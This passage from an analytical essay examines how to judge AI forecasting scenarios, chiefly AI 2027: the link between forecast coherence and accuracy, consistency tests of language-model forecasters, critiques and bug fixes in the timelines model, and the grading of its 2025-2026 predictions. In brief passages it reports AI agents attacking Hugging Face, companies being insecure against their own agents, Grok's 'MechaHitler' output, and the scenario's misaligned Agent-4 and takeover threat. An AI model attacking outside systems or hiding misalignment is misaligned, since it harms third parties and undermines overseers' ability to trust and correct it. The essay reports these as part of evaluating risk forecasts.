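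They propose that people estimate probabilities by recalling or imagining examples. Someone who considers more examples makes estimates that are closer to the true frequencies and closer to adding up. In their model, coherence and accuracy are always linked, but sometimes too weakly for a study to detect. This could explain why earlier researchers found almost no correlation between the two among economists who judged medical probabilities. The poker study is good evidence that coherence and accuracy go together when the true frequencies are fixed, but people who forecast AI have no fixed frequencies to learn from.

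### Tests on language models

Language models can answer thousands of related questions without remembering their earlier answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) used this to test forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Newer models have overtaken all eight, so the results are now mainly useful for showing how such a test works.

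The researchers used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that they had generated from news articles. All had known answers and concerned events that happened after the models' training data ended. The researchers built groups of logically related questions from these and applied ten checks. One check requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 100%. Another requires the probability that two events both happen to equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first.

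The researchers measured each forecaster's inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. They then compared these measurements with the forecasters' Brier scores. In the table, a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
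| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event is no more likely than something it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| The chances of two steps multiply correctly | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The chances of three steps multiply correctly | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks on sequences of steps predicted accuracy best, and they are also the most relevant to scenarios, which consist of such sequences. But Paleka and colleagues tested only a small selection of forecasters, and they point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the figures for all ten checks. A second measure of inconsistency correlated more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.85 and 0.66.

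A correlation like this doesn't mean that making a forecaster more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini by asking it related questions, replacing its probabilities with the nearest consistent ones, and using the corrected answer to the original question. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used in the correction, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy did not reliably improve.

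This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the guarantee applies to the total score for all the related questions, whereas the researchers were interested in the original one. A correction can improve the total while making one answer worse, as in the theft example. A forecaster can also pass several checks by answering 50% every time, as the four participants in the turtle experiments did.

More recent work suggests that language models' probabilities are still inconsistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. They found substantial incoherence, which was worse when the events had richer logical relationships. Irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold, so giving a language model a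 whole scenario and asking how likely it is may make its answers less coherent.

In *Latent Coherence* (2026), seven frontier models differed about 4.5-fold in how well they obeyed the law of total probability. Under this law, the chance of a takeover must equal the sum of its chance with a theft and its chance without one, each weighted by how likely that case is. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular questions and was a sign that the model's answer was wrong. This suggests using incoherence to find doubtful answers as well as to compare forecasters.

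*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from training. Three training runs gave Brier scores between 0.137 and 0.139, an improvement of about 9% on an existing forecaster's 0.1517. The test used 243 questions from prediction markets, which counted for half of the score, and 1,344 from datasets.

The score improved by about 20% on the negations of the same questions. A consistent forecaster gets the same score on a question and its negation, so the original forecaster was probably worse at the negated versions. The result is more encouraging for training than the failed attempt to correct GPT-4o-mini, because accuracy also improved on the original questions. But it is unclear how much of the gain came from greater consistency, because training can also improve a forecaster in other ways.

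### What carries over to scenarios

The theorem applies to the probabilities people attach to a scenario. Suppose a reader thinks an AI takeover by 2030 would require superintelligence by then, but gives the takeover a 20% chance and superintelligence only 15%. Changing both to 17.5% guarantees a better total score. It doesn't make 17.5% a good estimate, and a reader who starts with 90% and 95%, or with 1% and 2%, has no inconsistency to correct.

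Repairing a story offers no such guarantee, because a story can't compromise between two conflicting claims. In AI 2027, for example, games come out in July, too soon after the coding tool released that month. If the tool really comes out in July and the games in August, a writer who removes the contradiction by moving the tool to June will have two wrong dates instead of one.

The studies of people also give a reason to expect consistency to be less informative in a scenario than in separate answers. Coherence was most informative when people answered related questions far apart and couldn't easily adjust one answer to fit another. AI 2027 was written to fit together, so its consistency is weaker evidence of knowledge than the same consistency would be in independent answers.

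A scenario also provides fewer independent results. Paleka and colleagues could compare forecasters on more than a thousand questions about many subjects, but a scenario's many dated predictions depend on one another. If AI begins to speed up research two years later than in AI 2027, most of the scenario's events for 2027 will be late for the same reason, and counting each as a separate failure would exaggerate the evidence against the scenario.

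Forecasters of advanced AI also get little practice on the events that matter most. Wright, Bolger and Rowe reviewed research on experts in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* and concluded that experts often judge probabilities poorly when they lack relevant data or feedback on outcomes. Tournament forecasters learn whether they were right about an election or a missile test, but nobody has yet received feedback on a forecast of superintelligence. Even a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another may therefore be wrong about it.

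None of these studies compares the consistency of scenarios with their later accuracy. To do that, researchers could have judges rate many scenarios for consistency when they come out, and have other people check the dated claims years later without seeing the ratings. They would need about 85 scenarios for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 194 for a correlation of 0.2. They could make a small start with the IPCC's emissions storylines, because researchers have already scored their consistency and can now compare them with more than two decades of actual emissions, although the IPCC did not offer them as predictions.

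Testing the authors would be quicker. Someone could ask them for the chance that China steals a leading American model by a certain date, and the chance of an AI takeover if it does. Some weeks later, without looking at their earlier answers, the authors would give the chance that both happen. If they first said 30% and 50%, the consistent answer would be 15%. If they said 25%, readers would have a reason to doubt those numbers that editing the story could not have removed.

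## The case for judging a scenario by its inputs and its record

A scenario can be consistent, and its authors' probabilities coherent, even if its starting figures are wrong. Critics who put external checks first therefore examine its inputs, such as the data and trend lines behind its dates, and its record, meaning how its predictions compare with what happened. AI 2027 has now undergone both kinds of check.

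### titotal's critique of the curve

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model that accompanied AI 2027. The model estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder. That December, the AI Futures Project answered in detail in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Most of the dispute concerns the simpler of the model's two methods, which extends the trend in METR's time horizon. An AI's 80% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes 80% of the time.

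The method started from a horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in about 4.5 months. It gave a 45% weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third 3.65. In general, n doublings take:

time = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The first ten doublings take about 29 months and bring the horizon to 256 hours. The next ten take only another ten months. The total time approaches 45 months but never exceeds it, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. With a steady doubling time, 45 months would allow only ten doublings. These figures leave out AI's contribution to AI research, which shortens the times further.

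titotal argued that the authors had given this curve too much weight. METR's data showed a recent speed-up, but this could have been a blip or the start of a faster exponential trend. The authors agreed that the speed-up was weak evidence and that their original reasoning was underdeveloped. They nevertheless said they should have given the curve more weight, for two reasons. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and steady exponential growth never gets there. Long tasks also depend mainly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another better than specialised knowledge does.

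The first reason supports faster-than-exponential growth at some stage, but not this curve or an early start. Lifland tested the 10% figure against his sense of how much harder coding tasks become as they get longer. He estimated a reduction of about 7% per doubling when comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and about 30% when comparing weeks with years. By these estimates, the curve is too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He kept it because he found no better function that was equally simple.

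The choice of numbers matters a great deal, as the formula shows.

| Current doubling time | Reduction with each doubling | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 5% | 90 months |
| 4.5 months | 10% | 45 months |
| 4.5 months | 15% | 30 months |
| 5.5 months | 8% | 69 months |

The last row uses values close to those the authors preferred by December 2025. Their newer model measures doublings against growth in computing power and algorithms instead of against time, so 69 months is only a rough conversion.

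### The missing starting point

The formula doesn't include the starting horizon. titotal objected that the model's predicted horizon therefore reaches infinity on the same date whatever AI can do today. Suppose the best AI could only manage tasks of 15 nanoseconds. It would take 44 months, or about 36 doublings, to reach 15 minutes, and would then go from 15 minutes to infinity in the one month left. It would reach a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) only 11 months later than an AI that started at 15 minutes, a horizon 60 billion times longer.

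*Response to titotal's critique* says that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should shift the whole curve to the right. It ties the doubling time to AI's capability rather than the date, so a less capable AI should also improve more slowly. By this rule, the doubling just before 15 minutes took 5 months and the one before that took 5.6 months. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 159 years.

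The reply removes the absurd result, but it also shows that two seemingly separate inputs have to change together. Halving the starting horizon to 7.5 minutes and changing nothing else delays the one-year horizon by about one month. Shifting the curve as the authors recommend delays it by five months.

### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the model backwards to see what it implied about the past. For earlier years it gave progress multipliers below 1, as if AI tools had slowed researchers down. This conflicted with the authors' own estimates of how much AI had helped.

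The cause was a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on the speed of algorithmic research. In the model, AI speeds up this research about 1.1-fold at the start and 8.5-fold when the superhuman coder arrives. The code multiplied the whole figure by a constant factor for each equal amount of progress. Halfway to the superhuman coder, this gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. The same amount of progress before the start, it gives 0.40, which would mean researchers with AI worked at less than half their unaided speed. Lifland had meant to multiply only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, at the halfway point and 1.01 at the earlier one.

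Fixing the bug pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. Other corrections followed from titotal, a second critic, Peter Johnson, and the authors. With Lifland's inputs, all the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500.

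With the corrected model, the faster-than-exponential curve also now fits METR's older data well, while the exponential curve fits worse than before. The authors call the good fit partly luck, since they hadn't tested it before publishing. They give such tests limited weight because METR's series has few points and combines three sets of tasks. They also agree with titotal that very different curves can pass through the same points. Past data can therefore show that a model is bad, but several models that disagree about 2030 may fit the same data.

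After the corrections, readers who thought 2027 was likely because of the model had less reason to think so. The corrections don't directly refute the story, since the team developed it in parallel with the model and used the model largely as a sanity check.

### The graph that did not match the model

AI 2027's website also showed a graph of time horizons, with a curve that passed through the results of past AI systems and reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. titotal pointed out that the curve didn't come from the model. The authors replied that they had meant it as a simplified picture of the story, with each doubling 15% easier than the last, and agreed that they should have made this clearer.

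Well after the critique, the forecasters found an error in the curve. Their code was meant to make each doubling of the horizon 15% easier, but it did this for each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead. For a horizon of 16 minutes, doubling the horizon gives 32 minutes, while doubling its base-2 logarithm from 4 to 8 gives 256 minutes. The published curve rose too quickly in 2025, although it was close to the corrected curve at the start of 2027.

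The error changed how well the forecast seemed to be doing. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that METR's 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the original model, chosen from the runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027.

AI 2027 has the superhuman coder arriving 23 months after publication. At 1.04 times the scenario's pace, it would take about 22 months and arrive in February 2027, while at 0.66 times, it would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028. A reader who relied on the graph would have thought progress was a third slower than the scenario, when by the 1.04 figure it was on schedule.

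titotal's comparison of the graph with the model was a consistency check that required no knowledge of what happened after April 2025. It showed that anyone grading the forecast first had to decide which curve to use.

### Grading the 2025 predictions

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the rest of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 in the same way. They put overall progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they added a note that newer data suggested about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

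| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The best score on the coding test was 72% when the forecast began, so it rose by 2.5 percentage points instead of the predicted 13. Forecasters in a separate survey were also too optimistic about this test. They predicted 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%.

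The estimated speed-up of AI research was also behind pace, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting level. The speed-up did grow during 2025, and AI Futures Project has argued that the revision may make the grade too harsh.

The 65% depends on how the authors combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. If the seven computing predictions had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged 53%. The authors care more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies have, so they combined the results by category, which made their own forecast look worse than a simple average would have.

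They still graded themselves, and some grades required judgement. For example, AI 2027 predicted that 2025 would bring no further unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but users had partly prompted this, so the authors called it only a potential counterexample. They also admitted that one passage they graded as correct had already been true when they wrote it. They published a spreadsheet of the quantitative predictions and results, so others can check those grades.

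The authors also expected a pace below 100%, since their median dates for AGI were later than the story's. If AGI arrives in August 2027 in the story, 28 months after publication, then Kokotajlo's median of 2028 implied a pace of about 72% and Lifland's median of 2031 about 37%, taking the middle of each year. A result between 65% and 75% is close to what Kokotajlo expected and much faster than what Lifland expected.

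### Other graders and an earlier scenario

An outside project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, followed 53 of the scenario's predictions over the first year. It rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 27 predictions, or 51% of the total. That share rises to 61% if the predictions that are not yet testable are excluded, and to 87% if the emerging ones are excluded too, so the result depends on how the grader counts those two groups.

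The tracker's author also noticed that risks were arriving before the raw capabilities that were supposed to produce them. This makes it harder to correct the whole scenario with a single number, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did when they stretched its timeline by dividing it by 0.65, which moves the 2027 takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. If some events come early and others late, their order and effects may also change.

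FutureSearch also wrote a retrospective after a year. Its forecasters had found the scenario far-fetched and had expected superhuman coders later than the authors did, but they now thought many specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality. Their earlier scepticism makes their change of mind useful evidence, though they are not fully independent because they contributed to the original timelines forecast.

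Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has a longer record. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and described each year from 2022 to 2026. When Scott Alexander introduced AI 2027, he wrote that Kokotajlo had got almost everything right. Alexander listed two errors, both of timing. The scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as he feared.

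This record is a reason to take Kokotajlo's forecasts for the next few years seriously. But Alexander is a co-author of AI 2027, and people are more likely to remember a scenario that did well. If 50 people had written scenarios in 2021 and each had a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, there would have been a 92% chance that at least one would. Kokotajlo's scenario also ends before AGI, so it can't show how well he predicts what happens afterwards.

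### The 2026 predictions and the new forecasts

In August 2026 the authors' *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* graded AI 2027 again and put the pace at between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures used and how they were combined. Part of the rise from 65% came from dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, rather than from faster progress.

The authors considered the early 2026 chapter, on coding automation, very accurate, and the mid-2026 chapter more of a miss. In the mid-2026 chapter, China's government brings its AI companies together and prioritizes computing power, but there was no sign that this had happened. OpenBrain also has security good enough to stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees. The authors doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached that level, since neither company was secure against its own AI agents.

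They have also changed their forecasts in response to the record. The table shows their median dates for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

| Forecaster | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |

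In 2025, when the medians moved to later dates, Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as a sign that the scenario had failed. The medians then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 because of METR's revised tests and new models. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo, which led him to lower his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. His median has moved by about two years in less than one year, so readers shouldn't treat any single version as precise.

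By August the authors preferred a different input, the factor by which AI speeds up coding at AI companies. In their simple version, the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. Kokotajlo estimates that the current speed-up is 2-fold, so the speed-up minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

Other estimates of the current speed-up give very different dates. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 times, though employees may overestimate the benefit.

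| Current coding speed-up | Doublings needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

Better measurements of this one number would therefore do more to settle the dispute over dates than another check of the story's plot. The update reports that Kokotajlo reached similar dates using METR's horizon, the coding speed-up and company revenue. This agreement supports the dates only modestly, because he chose the inputs for all three.

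### How the real race compares

AI 2027 has one leading company, with its American rivals three to nine months behind. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded this in February 2026, they put the leader's advantage at zero to two months. The race was still close in September, when Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single capability score, gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models 165 and 167 in the same week. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year, a two-point gap is about 1.6 months of progress.

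The scores cover only released models, and a company may have something much better in private. The authors could also repeat their argument that gaps will widen once AI greatly accelerates AI research. But so far the evidence favours critics who doubted that one company would be far ahead. It also supports the premise Buterin's argument needs, that somebody else has AI nearly as strong as the leader's.

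The story's Chinese company is about six months behind in mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls this "basically right" and cites a gap of about four months on Epoch's index. Its authors suspected the true gap was larger, because a four-month gap would mean China already had a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and they doubted it did. Epoch has also estimated a four-month lag for open models, which anyone can download. That measure is different because not all open models are Chinese, and a Chinese company may not make its best model open.

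The clearest difference is in how companies respond to warnings. In the race ending, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of misalignment and asks to shelve Agent-4, but the oversight committee narrowly votes to keep using it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training that August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

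These pauses are consistent with AI 2027, which has a slowdown ending and places the decisive vote in October 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work while a rival was less than two months behind, so a close race doesn't by itself rule out a short pause, though a company might behave differently when it thinks superintelligence is months away. The August median forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so expecting more pauses implies later dates.

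### Whether the early years test the later ones

Defenders of consistency checks can reply that a good record for 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence for the scenario's predictions about 2027. Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly continues existing trends. After that, it depends on AI speeding up AI research. People who expect slower change also predicted better coding agents and higher revenue.

Suppose a reader gives such a takeoff a 20% chance. They think a record as good as AI 2027's had a 60% chance if the takeoff is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't. The record then raises their 20% to only 27%. A bad record could have had a larger effect. Suppose they also thought coding agents had a 5% chance of stalling in 2025 if the takeoff was coming and a 35% chance if it wasn't. A stall would then have cut their 20% to about 3%.

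The early record is weakest on alignment, the question that separates the two endings. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can yet grade claims about alignment as they grade benchmark scores, because a model that seems aligned may just not have gone wrong yet. The post predicted that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

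### Being right for the wrong reasons

A forecast can also match events because its errors cancel out, and someone who checks only the fit would miss them. This happened in the timelines model. Before the bug was fixed, the exponential curve matched METR's early data fairly well. Its doubling time was too short for those years, but the bug slowed past research in the model by about enough to compensate.

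The reverse also happens. Another commenter on the grading quoted Alexander's review of an older forecast, in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would become transformative from the computing power it would need. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it turned out to be about 200%, which made her date wrong. One critic had correctly warned that her complicated model depended on one or two uncertain numbers, although he expected the problem to come from chips.

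A reader needs to check a scenario's inputs and results separately. AI 2027's revenue forecast, for example, was only slightly too low, but that doesn't confirm its estimate of how much AI speeds up research. A company can earn a lot from AI that helps its customers even if that AI doesn't make the company much faster at building its next model.

### Deciding before the record is complete

A scenario's record also arrives late. titotal argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on models that lack strong conceptual reasons or empirical support, and should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* replies that such plans may not exist in AI governance, and that ignoring short timelines could leave people unprepared for mass unemployment and other harms, which may be worse than preparing too early.

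Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which takes years to pay off. If they ignore AGI, they are in effect assuming it is far away. He would rather they make a rough estimate, such as a 10% chance that it arrives before they graduate, and then decide whether the degree is still worth it.

This is a good reason to use an uncertain forecast, but not to use it without checking it. titotal's critique appeared about two months after AI 2027, and its authors published their first grades after ten months. By the end of 2025, before any of the scenario's predictions for 2026 had come due, the prospective law student could have replaced the model's 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 with the corrected 30%.
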